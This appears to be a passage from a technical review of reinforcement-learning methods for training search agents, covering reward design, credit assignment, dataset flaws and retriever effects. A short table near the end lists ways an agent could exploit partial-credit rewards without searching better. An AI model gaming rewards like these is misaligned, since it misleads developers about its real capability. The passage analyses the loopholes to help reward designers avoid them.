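Search-R1's prompt allows the agent to answer without searching. But when Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the released 7-billion-parameter model on the seven datasets in *AdaSearch*, it searched for every question, including the 27.6% that it could answer correctly from memory. This behaviour is consistent with the reward, which does not penalise unnecessary searches, and such searches may occasionally help.

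The obvious remedy is to penalize each search. Lin and colleagues tried a reward of 1 minus 0.05 per search for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. Even this small penalty can have a large effect, because they trained with GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group and so removes the scale of their differences. Suppose a group consists of two correct rollouts, one with no search and one with a single search. Their rewards are 1.00 and 0.95, but their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. Training therefore strongly discourages searching on easy questions, and the agent may also search less on questions that require it.

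AdaSearch trains the decision to search separately from the answer. In the first stage, the model answers every question both from memory and with search, and earns a reward of 1 for an exact match in either case. The trained model then answers each question from memory several times. If at least half of these answers contain the gold answer, the question gets the label "yes", and otherwise "no". In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it can answer from memory and earns a reward of 1 for predicting the label. In use, it makes this decision first, then answers with the prompt for memory or for search accordingly.

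| Average exact match (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 23.1 | 29.6 |
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Charge for each search | 33.2 | 36.2 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 39.0 |

AdaSearch made 34 to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and scored about 2 points lower on exact match. Its decisions about when to search are less reliable than these results suggest. When the models chose to rely on memory, Qwen answered correctly only 45% of the time and Llama 53%. Exact match understates their accuracy, and searching would not have corrected every wrong answer. Still, when the agent reasons that it already knows something, that is weak evidence that it does.

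### Which parts of the recipe matter

The first papers each presented a complete system, so they could not show which design choices produced the gains. Three studies from 2026 varied these choices one at a time, and several of their results contradict the earlier advice.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*) began by repeating Search-R1 with the same models, data and retriever. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.3%, compared with the published 43.1%, and they could not close the gap. This 2.8-point gap is larger than many of the differences these papers report between methods, so a difference of a point or two in a single comparison is weak evidence that one method is better.

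They then removed the instruction to reason before every action. Exact match rose to 42.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 28.9% to 29.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The gains are small, but training also became more stable. With the original prompt, the model eventually filled its output with reasoning tags and performance collapsed. Xu, Lu and colleagues also found that rollouts with longer reasoning were less accurate, but this is weaker evidence, because harder questions probably call for more reasoning.

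Their next experiment compared training algorithms, using exact match as the reward. REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest, weights each rollout by its reward and uses no critic or group average.

| Algorithm | Exact match, 7B (%) | Searches per question, 7B | Exact match, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 1.35 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 1.44 | 31.5 |
| PPO | 42.2 | 1.97 | 29.7 |

Jin and colleagues recommended PPO because GRPO tended to collapse late in training. Xu, Lu and colleagues confirm that GRPO is unstable but find PPO less accurate than both GRPO and REINFORCE. Jin and colleagues' own results already contained some evidence of this. GRPO beat PPO by about a point in three of their four comparisons, and when they used GRPO with only one rollout per question, which makes it equivalent to REINFORCE, the score rose from 35.0% to 41.0%.

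The search counts also complicate Jin and colleagues' account of training, in which the agent learned to search more often as its reward rose. On the three datasets of simpler questions, the PPO agent searched twice per question and the REINFORCE agent once, but both scored 52.0%. With every algorithm, the 3-billion-parameter model ended up searching exactly once per question, even for questions that need several searches, so it was in effect a query rewriter that also answers.

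Xu, Lu and colleagues also replaced exact match with token-F1, the reward used in R1-Searcher and ReSearch, and training collapsed. Deducting 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and 0.1 if it never answered prevented the collapse and gave slightly better results than exact match. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with these deductions, REINFORCE and the shorter prompt reached 44.2%, which is 3.9 points above their own reproduction of Search-R1 but only 1.1 above Search-R1's published score.

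*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of the search request can matter more than the algorithm. Instruction-tuned models have usually learned a standard format for calling tools. Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% with that format and 42.4% with Search-R1's tags. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.2% and 39.6%. A difference of 6 or 7 points between agents can therefore come from the request format rather than from how well they search.

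Further experiments tested whether intermediate rewards for individual steps improve on a reward for the answer alone. The answer-only reward performed best in three of five settings, which supports the simple design used in the first papers.

More training did not help much either. Zhao, Ding and colleagues trained on 9,000 questions five times, 15,000 three times and 45,000 once, and the best versions scored about the same. Most runs peaked in the first half of training. Allowing 32 searches instead of 4, in both training and testing, lowered scores by about 5% for three of the four methods. They point out that almost all questions in these datasets need no more than eight searches, so the test is weak evidence about agents that do harder research.

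Wan and colleagues studied such harder questions with a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches and reads live web pages. Their starting point used GRPO and token-F1 and answered 61.4% of the test questions. The final version answered 71.1%, after four changes:

- a language model judged whether the answer was correct
- an algorithm called RLOO replaced GRPO
- the researchers removed unsuitable training questions
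- during testing, the agent could recover from a badly formatted request instead of failing at once

The judge matters because word overlap is a poor measure of correctness. If the gold answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the wrong answer "Jackson, Mississippi" has a token-F1 of 0.5. A model related to the training judge marked the final test, which could have favoured an agent trained on that judge's decisions. But a judge from a different company worked equally well in training, so any such bias is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

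RLOO compares each rollout with others for the same question, as GRPO does, but generates new rollouts for every update. GRPO makes several updates from one batch, so the later updates use rollouts from an outdated version of the model. Wan and colleagues attribute RLOO's advantage to its fresh rollouts. But when Zhao, Ding and colleagues made the rollouts progressively more outdated, only Qwen3-8B got worse. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which Wan and colleagues used, showed no consistent decline, so the explanation remains uncertain.

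Wan and colleagues used a language model to filter out 62% of the questions in the original three datasets because the question or its reference answer was faulty. They then had the agent attempt each remaining question 256 times and kept those it answered correctly on a small or moderate share of attempts, up to half for the easier datasets. The 5,512 questions they kept were much less likely than the original set to give every rollout in a group the same reward. The researchers also found that a bonus for correct formatting, which R1-Searcher, ReSearch and ExpandSearch all use, made almost no difference.

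### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Moonshot AI all offer research agents that search the web and write reports. Moonshot credits "end-to-end RL training" in the title of its June 2025 announcement of Kimi-Researcher.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes an agent that works with several tools and treats each research task as one rollout. A judge model scores the agent's finished report against a list of criteria written in advance, and the scores become the reward. This is still an outcome reward, because it credits a query only through the finished report. But a list of criteria can cover more of what a user wanted than a single gold answer can.

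StepFun trains with PPO, which did worst in Xu, Lu and colleagues' comparison. In its technical report, StepFun argues that PPO's critic helps because writing a report takes many rounds of tool use, and the critic can assign a value to each token separately. Xu, Lu and colleagues tested on short-answer questions with about two searches each, so their result may not apply to such long tasks.

### Better answers from weaker queries

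Zhao, Ding and colleagues also found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of these agents train on is missing 295,331 of the documents that three datasets list as evidence. Of the researchers' 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked evidence that the agent was supposed to find.

The Search-R1 agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. For 831 of them, every rollout was correct, which produces no training update, just as when every rollout is wrong and earns zero. The other 866 had both right and wrong answers, so training reinforced whatever queries happened to precede a right one. Zhao, Ding and colleagues attribute many of the correct answers to guesses from memory, though another Wikipedia page may sometimes have contained the same fact.

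Agents trained on the incomplete document collection scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained on a repaired one, a larger difference than the one between training algorithms. Dropping the affected questions from training almost eliminated the gap. Search-R1 ranked first of four methods with the repaired collection but third with the original, so some published rankings may depend on which documents were missing.

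The researchers then examined the queries themselves, using 2,000 questions with labelled evidence. At each step of a trained agent's rollout, they gave the untrained model the same search history and asked it for the next query. The trained Search-R1 agent's queries retrieved 37.2% of the supporting documents on average, while the untrained model's retrieved 41.7%. Only 4.2% of the trained agent's results repeated documents from earlier steps, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

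Training on answers therefore taught the agent to look in new places, while each query found less of the evidence. The two changes may be connected, because if recall also counts documents found in earlier steps, an agent that avoids repeating itself will score lower without searching any worse. Even so, the result contradicts the natural reading of the first papers, that an agent which answers more questions correctly must have learned to write better queries.

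## Assigning credit to individual queries

Suppose a search agent answers a question correctly after five queries. Three of them find the evidence, one repeats an earlier query, and one returns nothing relevant. In a second attempt, four queries find all the evidence, but the agent misreads a passage and answers incorrectly. If a GRPO group contains only these two rollouts and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every query in the first rollout has an advantage of +1 and every query in the second has −1. Training then makes the repeated query more likely and the four good queries less likely.

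Over many rollouts, these errors partly cancel out. Good queries appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so on average training favours them. This is why Search-R1 could learn from answers alone. But a repeated query may appear about equally often in successful and failed rollouts, so training does little to remove it. The problem of working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

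### Search faults under an answer-only reward

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents with GRPO and an exact-match reward, much as in Search-R1, and looked for three faults: answering without searching, repeating a query, and writing an invalid query, such as one with a broken tag or only punctuation. At least one of these faults occurred in 23.4% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's rollouts. The paper's other figures imply about 11% for the 7-billion-parameter agent.

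For the smaller agent, the retrieved text contained the gold answer in 43.2% of the faulty rollouts and 64.5% of the others. For the larger agent, the figures were 37.4% and 67.9%. These gaps probably overstate the harm. An agent that doesn't search retrieves nothing, so its rollout counts as a failure here even if the agent could answer correctly without searching. A hard question can also make an agent both repeat itself and fail. Most rollouts whose retrieved text lacked the answer had none of the three faults (about two-thirds for the smaller agent and four-fifths for the larger).

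### Learning to search before learning to answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues address this problem with DeSA, which trains the agent in two stages. In the first, a rollout earns 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, and 0 otherwise. They call this recall, though it is an answer-span hit over the whole rollout. The second stage uses exact match. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter agent.

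| Training | Rollouts with a fault (%) | Gold answer retrieved (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| DeSA, after the first stage | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| DeSA, after both stages | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

The second stage halved the fault rate again, although it used the same answer reward that had left many faults when used alone. An answer reward can therefore improve searching in an agent that already searches fairly well. The faults seem to depend on the agent's starting point as well as on the reward.

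The smaller DeSA agent averaged 36.3% exact match over Search-R1's seven datasets, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1. With larger agents, DeSA averaged 41.8% and Search-R1 39.6%. These gains are modest, as both are smaller than the 2.8 points by which Xu, Lu and colleagues fell short of Search-R1's published score when they repeated its training.

Simpler versions of the remedy scored lower with the smaller agent. Training in a single stage, with half the reward for retrieving the answer and half for stating it, reached 35.0%. Deducting 0.2 for faulty rollouts during the first stage lowered the final score to 34.7%. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that the deduction made the agent's behaviour more stable but seemed to limit how much it retrieved.

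The first stage must also end at the right time. Exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then fell abruptly, while the recall score continued to rise. When the second stage began after this collapse, the agent needed much more training to recover and was less stable. Developers therefore have to monitor answer accuracy even though the first-stage reward does not measure it. Systems like s3 avoid this problem by having a separate model generate the answer.

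### Recall over the whole rollout

Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *T-Search*, describe an agent that finds evidence and leaves the answer to another model. It searches in up to five rounds and returns at most ten ranked passages. If $F$ is the set of passages it returns and $G$ is the set of gold passages, the reward is

$$r=\frac{|F\cap G|}{|G|}$$

The researchers first tried precision and F1, which weights precision and recall equally, as rewards. Early in training, these rewards taught the agent to search less, return only a few passages and stop with incomplete evidence. Suppose a question has four gold passages and the agent has found two. It can stop and return those two, or keep searching and return ten passages that include all four. Stopping earns the higher reward under both precision (1.0 versus 0.4) and F1 (0.67 versus 0.57), even though it misses half the evidence.

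| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and return two passages | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Continue and return ten passages | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Returning exactly the four gold passages would score 1 on every measure, but an agent early in training can't tell which passages those are. It scores better by stopping early if the measure is precision or F1, and by continuing if the measure is recall. The limit of ten passages prevents it from raising recall by returning everything. AutoBool reports a similar experience from training with F3, though Tsymboi and colleagues give no figures for their early runs.

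With recall as the reward, the agent searched more times per question as training went on. Its average recall on training questions rose 9 percentage points to 53% in English and 13 points to 40% in Russian. Across seven benchmarks, the finished agent found 56.0% of the gold evidence, compared with 41.5% for the original model, but part of that gain came from an earlier imitation stage.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, use a much more elaborate reward for a similar agent with 20 billion parameters. The agent keeps a list of up to 30 documents, which it can edit as it searches, and it has tools for rereading documents and checking claims against them. At the end of the rollout it receives

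$$\begin{aligned}R={}&0.7\,F_2+0.3\,r_{\text{seen}}+0.8\,a_{\text{kept}}+0.4\,a_{\text{seen}}+\mathbf 1[a_{\text{kept}}>0]\\&+0.15\min(n/6,\,1)-0.35\,(a_{\text{seen}}-a_{\text{kept}})_+-\text{turn penalty}\end{aligned}$$

$F_2$ combines the precision and recall of the final list, with more weight on recall, and $r_{\text{seen}}$ is the share of relevant documents that appeared at any point in the rollout. $a_{\text{seen}}$ is the share of answer-containing documents that appeared, and $a_{\text{kept}}$ is the share of them on the final list. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ adds one point if the final list includes any document that contains the answer, and $n$ is the number of different tools the agent used. The turn penalty is at most 0.02, and the total reward for an empty list is −0.2.

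If only one document contains the answer, an agent that finds and keeps it earns 2.2 from the three positive answer terms. An agent that finds it but leaves it off the list earns 0.4 and loses 0.35, for a net of 0.05, which is hardly more than if it had never found the document. The reward therefore strongly encourages careful selection as well as searching.

Without the bonus for using different tools, the agent learned to send many searches and neglected selecting and checking documents, and the recall of its final list levelled off at about 53%. With the bonus, recall reached about 60%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

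Tsymboi and colleagues later tested both agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages. T-Search found 65.4% of the evidence and Harness-1 found 40.4%. Jiang, Shi and colleagues report 58.4% for Harness-1 on the same benchmark, but they allowed it 30 documents instead of ten and used a reranker. The agents also differ in their underlying models and tools, so T-Search's lead is not evidence that a simple recall reward works better than a complicated one.

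Both agents receive a single reward at the end of each rollout, so if one finds all the evidence, its wasted queries get credit along with the useful ones.

### Sub-goals and scores for reasoning

To answer a hard question, an agent often has to identify several people, places or events along the way. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, had a large model mark these as sub-goals in 18,000 questions and give each a weight $s_i$, with the weights for each question adding up to 1. The reward is

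$$R=R_{\text{final}}+0.3\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{solved}}s_i$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that solves sub-goals worth 0.5 and 0.3 but gives the wrong answer earns 0.24. A correct answer always earns at least 1, so it outranks any wrong one.

Removing the sub-goal reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 23.2% to 21.4% and its average on Search-R1's seven datasets from 46.2% to 44.9%. Leaving out the imitation stage before reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus far more, to 10.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to the low success rate of an untrained agent.

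Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, score the agent's intermediate work without any labels beyond the gold answer. Their agent can split a question into smaller ones. To estimate how well a search has answered a sub-question $x$, a program compares its embedding with those of the top three documents:

$$R_{\text{ans}}(x)=\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\left(\phi(x),\phi(d_j)\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is an embedding model, and the cosine is close to 1 for texts it treats as similar. A second score, $R_{\text{dec}}$, is high when the sub-questions together cover the original question but differ from each other. The full reward is

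$$r=\text{EM}+\beta\,(1-\text{EM})\cdot\tfrac12\left(\bar R_{\text{ans}}+\bar R_{\text{dec}}\right)+r_{\text{format}}$$

The bars mark averages over the rollout. The weight $\beta$ shrinks as the agent answers more questions correctly. The factor $1-\text{EM}$ makes these scores count only when the answer is wrong. Petcu and colleagues first added the scores to every rollout, but this penalised correct answers that followed clumsy sub-questions.

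The results depend heavily on the starting model. The table gives average exact match over Search-R1's seven datasets for 3-billion-parameter agents trained with GRPO.

| Agent | From the base model (%) | From the instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| Prompted to split questions, answer reward only | 32.2 | |
| SubSearch | 36.7 | 30.3 |

When training started from the base model, the intermediate scores added 4.5 points beyond the prompt to split questions. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, SubSearch did worse than Search-R1, and the researchers stopped training after 200 steps instead of 600 because such models tended to collapse earlier. Results also varied by question type. In a separate comparison of rewards, the sub-question score raised exact match on HotpotQA from 30.5% to 35.6%, but lowered it from 44.3% to 42.0% on Natural Questions,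 where most questions don't need splitting.

### Information gained at each turn

A different approach gives each search its own reward. Information gain policy optimisation (IGPO), as *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, measures how much each turn changes the probability that the policy assigns to the gold answer. If that answer consists of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$ and $h_t$ is everything in the rollout up to turn $t$, the gain $g_t$ is

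$$p_t=\exp\left(\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\,|\,h_t,a_{<j})\right),\qquad g_t=p_t-p_{t-1}$$

Dividing by $L$ keeps long answers from having tiny probabilities just because they are long. The reward for each search turn is its gain, and the reward for the last turn is the score for the final answer.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, use the example of a question about who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. With invented queries and probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

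| Query | What it finds | Probability of "James Cameron" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any search) | | 0.10 | |
| Best Actor winner The Revenant | Leonardo DiCaprio | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Best Actor winner The Revenant | The same page | 0.30 | 0 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio 1997 film | *Titanic* | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| 1997 film directors | A list of other directors | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The repeated query now receives no reward, and the distracting one receives a slightly negative reward. The gains add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so an agent can't increase the total just by searching more often. The method doesn't need labelled documents and adds only one calculation after each turn.

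The measure is less reliable when a useful step only helps later. If the policy doesn't connect DiCaprio with *Titanic*, the first search may leave the probability at 0.10, and the next search then gets all the credit. The probability also comes from the policy itself. When the policy can already answer the question, the probability starts close to 1, and even excellent evidence gets almost no credit. This discourages needless searches, but it also gives the agent little reason to check its answer.

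*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to tree-structured rollouts, and *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) extends it to distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher.

### Conflicting evidence on partial credit

In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a recall bonus and found no benefit. They trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on questions that a program built from linked Wikipedia entries, so they knew which people, places or other entities the agent had to find. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer earned $\lambda$ times the share of those entities that appeared in the retrieved text. They capped the total at 1.

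| Correct answers (%) | No bonus | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench-DS | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

All three are tests of difficult web research, and the last two are in Chinese. With the largest bonus, the average reward during training was about 0.2 higher than without it, but the agent did not answer more questions correctly.

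Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The bonus went to the whole rollout, so the step that found an entity received no clear credit. The training questions may also have been easy enough for the agent to learn most of what it needed from the answer reward.

The way they selected questions supports the second explanation. They kept those that the agent had answered correctly in 25 to 75% of attempts, and trained with groups of eight rollouts. Even at a 25% success rate, all eight would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Partial credit is most valuable in these rare groups, because an answer reward gives no training signal when every rollout fails.

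Zhao, Li and colleagues tried a very similar reward, called E-GRPO, and reported the opposite result. A correct answer again earns 1, and a wrong one earns partial credit for the entities found. In their example, an agent that identifies DiCaprio but not *Titanic*, and then names the wrong director, gets half the available credit. They reported higher accuracy and fewer tool calls than with ordinary GRPO across 11 benchmarks.

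E-GRPO also gives one reward to the whole rollout, so InfoAgent's first explanation can't be sufficient. The two rewards also differ in ways that might matter. InfoAgent checks for the entities in the retrieved text, while E-GRPO requires the agent to name them in its own reasoning. E-GRPO also divides each rollout's share of entities by the highest share in its group, so the best of several weak rollouts still gets the maximum partial credit.

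Before training with this reward, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared correct and wrong rollouts for the same questions. The correct rollouts named more of the entities for 1,939 questions, and the wrong ones named more for 487. Named entities are therefore a reasonable sign of progress. But an agent that has found the answer will mention more of them, so the comparison doesn't show that rewarding these mentions improves searching.

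### Labelled evidence and new loopholes

DeSA, SubSearch and IGPO need only gold answers. T-Search and Harness-1 also need relevance labels for documents, which would be expensive to collect by hand for thousands of multi-step questions. Synthetic questions reduce this cost because a program chooses the facts, then writes a question that requires them. InfoAgent and E-GRPO reuse entities left over from this process, so their extra labels are almost free.

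Dataset builders still have to check that each question needs its labelled evidence. Tsymboi and colleagues had a model try to answer each question with one gold passage removed at a time, and dropped the passages it didn't need. They also tested whether a model could answer from memory or find the evidence with a single query. About 40,000 of the 67,000 questions remained after these checks. They acknowledge that the removal test depends on the model used and doesn't rule out other ways to reach the answer. If an agent finds the same fact on an unlabelled page, it gets no credit for it under a recall reward, but would get full reward for the correct answer under an answer reward.

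Each added reward also gives the agent something new to exploit. The examples in the table follow from the formulas, though an agent might never discover them.

| Reward | A way to earn it without searching better |
|---|---|
| Recall of gold passages (T-Search) | Fill every remaining place on the list with guesses |
| Variety of tools (Harness-1) | Call each tool once for no purpose |
| Entities named in the reasoning (E-GRPO) | List many plausible names |
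| Similarity of queries and documents (SubSearch) | Write queries that echo article titles |
| Information gain (IGPO) | Find a page that states the answer without supporting it |

A common safeguard is to make partial credit worth less than a correct answer, as InfoFlow does with its weight of 0.3. Other designs give extra rewards only when the answer is correct. With GRPO, the lower weight offers no protection when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. Two wrong rollouts that earn 0.12 and 0.15 for their sub-goals get the same advantages as a wrong answer and a right one. On the hardest questions, where partial credit is most useful, exploiting a loophole in it can therefore influence training as strongly as answering correctly.

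## How the search engine used in training shapes the queries

A policy earns its reward by running queries on one search engine, so training teaches it what works on that engine as well as how to look for information. Splitting a hard question into searchable parts should help on any engine, but wording that suits one may not help on another. Developers often have to switch engines because live search is too expensive to use in training or because a company replaces its retriever.

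### A different style for each retriever

Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train query rewriters on BM25 and three dense retrievers, with NDCG@10 as the reward. One of the dense retrievers, Contriever, was trained on pairs of passages from the same Wikipedia article, so its training data contained no questions. The other two, the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the stronger Qwen3-Embedding, were trained on large sets of labelled pairs.

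The rewriters ended up with different styles. Question-like queries worked better with Qwen3-Embedding. The published examples for the other styles include these:

| Retriever | User's question | Wording the rewriter settled on |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | who does dwyane wade play for right now? | Dwyane Wade current team |
| Contriever | Who wrote God's Plan? | A paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia, naming Drake as the writer and describing the song's album, sound and chart success |
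| Contriever, larger rewriter | Is it possible to be white and latino? | Being white and Latino |

The researchers also varied the amount of guidance in the rewriter's prompt. A general prompt listed five ways to rewrite a query without naming the retriever. An exploratory prompt included the retriever's name, a brief description of it and an instruction to work out a strategy. A specific prompt prescribed keywords for BM25 and, for Contriever, an invented document resembling the target. The table gives average NDCG@10 on RAGBench, a collection covering fields such as finance, law and healthcare.

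| Retriever | User's own question | General prompt | Exploratory prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | | |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 61.5 | 64.1 | | |

With the exploratory prompt for Contriever, the rewriter settled early on keyword queries and stopped improving after about 200 steps. With BM25, the same kind of prompt gave the best result. Yuan and colleagues explain that language models' pretraining data includes a lot of text about BM25, so the models can find a good strategy without expert advice, whereas such advice helps more with a retriever that the data barely covers.

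The prompts in the Dwyane Wade and "God's Plan" examples named the retriever, so the reward alone did not produce those query styles. Training with the general prompt is clearer evidence of the reward's effect, because it improved BM25 and Contriever by 8 to 9 points without identifying either. On 14 datasets from the BEIR benchmark, the trained rewriter raised Contriever's average from 28.8 to 35.0, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given advice specific to Contriever but not trained for the task, lowered it to 27.4.

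The trained rewriter made results worse on three of the 14 datasets. The largest drop was on Quora, from 83.4 to 77.3. The documents in that dataset are other people's questions, and the user's own question presumably resembles them more than a query written like an encyclopedia entry does.

Larger rewriters found better strategies. Rewards plateaued for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model earned lower rewards at first because it tried a wider range of styles, but it later rose above that plateau. With the exploratory prompt for Contriever, it learned that short statements could work better than questions or invented documents. For example, "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965, while "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542.

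Yuan and colleagues also trained rewriters to search twice, reading the first results before writing the second query. The reward was half the first query's score plus all of the second's. Training collapsed when they used 16 independent rollouts per question. One rollout's queries might score 0.8 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.9, while another's score 0.2 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.7. GRPO would then give more credit to the second query in the first rollout, even though it scored lower than the second query in the other.

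Branching rollouts correct this error. The policy writes four first queries, then four second queries for each. The program compares each second query only with the three others that follow the same first query, so the first query's score cancels out. It evaluates a first query by its own score and the average score of its four second queries. This made training more stable, but the second search added less than a point to Contriever's average.

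### Moving a policy to another engine

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a policy trained for one retriever generally does not transfer reliably to others. They do not report running one retriever's queries on another, however. They measured how much the successful queries for two retrievers, $A$ and $B$, differ:

$$D^2(A,B)=\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{q\sim A}[\phi(q)]-\mathbb{E}_{q\sim B}[\phi(q)]\,\right\|^2$$

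Here $\phi$ maps each query to a point in an abstract space, and the formula compares the average positions of the two sets of queries. Multiplied by 100, the result was usually below 2 when $\phi$ represented meaning. It was often above 20 when $\phi$ represented the words used, with more weight on rare ones, especially between BM25 and dense retrievers. The researchers infer that the rewriters look for the same information in different styles, and that the difference in style stops a policy from transferring.

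This evidence is indirect. The two measurements use different formulas, one with an adjustable width, so the gap between 2 and 20 means little by itself. A large difference in style also doesn't show that a query will fail. The "God's Plan" paragraph looks nothing like a list of keywords, but it might work well with BM25 because it contains the song's title and many words that an article about the song would use.

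Several of Search-R1's developers had already tested the search engine's effect directly in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). They trained 7-billion-parameter agents with PPO and an exact-match reward, giving each agent a different search engine. One engine returned random passages, and the others were BM25, the dense retriever E5 with a fast approximate search, and E5 with an exact search. All four drew on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

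Training with stronger search engines was more stable and produced better agents. When each agent was tested with the engine it had trained with, average exact match was 24.1% for random passages, 35.2% for BM25, 37.9% for approximate E5 and 43.0% for exact E5. The agent that received random passages soon stopped searching, while the BM25 agent searched more and more to make up for poor results. The E5 agents needed fewer searches.

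One test question was which Hells Angel stabbed an audience member at a rock concert in 1969. The E5 agent used the question almost word for word as its query, found a page about the victim's death and answered correctly. The BM25 agent first searched for "Hells Angel member at 1969 counterculture-era rock concert in the United States" and found that the concert was at Altamont. It then added "Altamont Free Concert" to its query and got a page about the Rolling Stones. It put the word "individual" in front of nearly the same query, got the same page again and answered incorrectly.

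Jin, Yoon and colleagues then tested each agent with every engine, including Google, on 512 questions from three datasets. The table shows the average score across the three datasets.

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 (%) | Approximate E5 (%) | Exact E5 (%) | Google (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 45.0 |
| Approximate E5 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 48.8 |
| Exact E5 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 48.5 |

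No agent did best on the engine it had trained with. Of all the agents, the one trained with BM25 scored lowest on BM25 and highest on exact E5, though gaps of two or three points could be due to chance with so few questions. Changing the engine at test time affected scores far more than changing it in training. Every agent scored at least 11 points higher with Google than with the next best engine, probably in part because Google searches the whole web instead of an old copy of Wikipedia.

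The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Yuan and colleagues compared the wording of queries, while Jin, Yoon and colleagues compared the answers of agents that can search again after a bad result or answer from memory. The rewards also differ. A ranking score rises with every small improvement in wording, whereas exact match rewards only a right answer. In the Altamont example, the BM25 agent wrote full phrases rather than the compact keywords that suit BM25, so it seems to have had little engine-specific style to lose.

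In other studies, query writers mostly kept some of their advantage when researchers moved them to new retrievers. Coelho et al. trained their conversational rewriter with BM25 and found that it remained effective with a dense retriever. The rewriter reads the results of each rewrite before writing the next, which may help it adjust to an unfamiliar engine. *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that writes queries to find software tools.

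In *When should I search more*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter rewriter that can split a question into several queries. The rewriter adapted to its engine, learning to write a different number of queries for BM25 than for the dense retriever ANCE. It still raised recall in the top four results on a new dataset with two retrievers it had not trained with, from 62.5% to 65.5% with one and from 45.7% to 49.7% with the other.

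These tests compare the transferred policy with the user's own question or with untrained methods, but not with a policy trained on the new engine. A transferred rewriter could therefore be useful and still perform well below one trained on that engine. The slight losses in two of Tu and colleagues' tests with an unfamiliar retriever also suggest that changing engines can limit performance, though those losses may be due to chance.

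### Wikipedia, the live web or an imitation

The search engine also determines which documents an agent can retrieve during training. Most of the agents described so far trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents must train on the live web to cope with it. For *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that writes imitation search results.

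| | Fixed Wikipedia index | Live web | Imitated search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The developers' own hardware, with no fee per search | Search fees and many servers to fetch pages | GPUs to run the imitating model |
| Noise | Steady results, but some evidence is missing | Failed requests, blocked pages and changing results | An amount the developers choose |
| Control over documents | Developers can add or remove pages | Very little | Developers can ask for useful or useless results |

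A search engine can return consistent results and still produce a flawed reward. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found gaps in the usual copy of Wikipedia that led training to reward guesses from memory. Developers can fill such gaps in a Wikipedia copy, but not in the live web.

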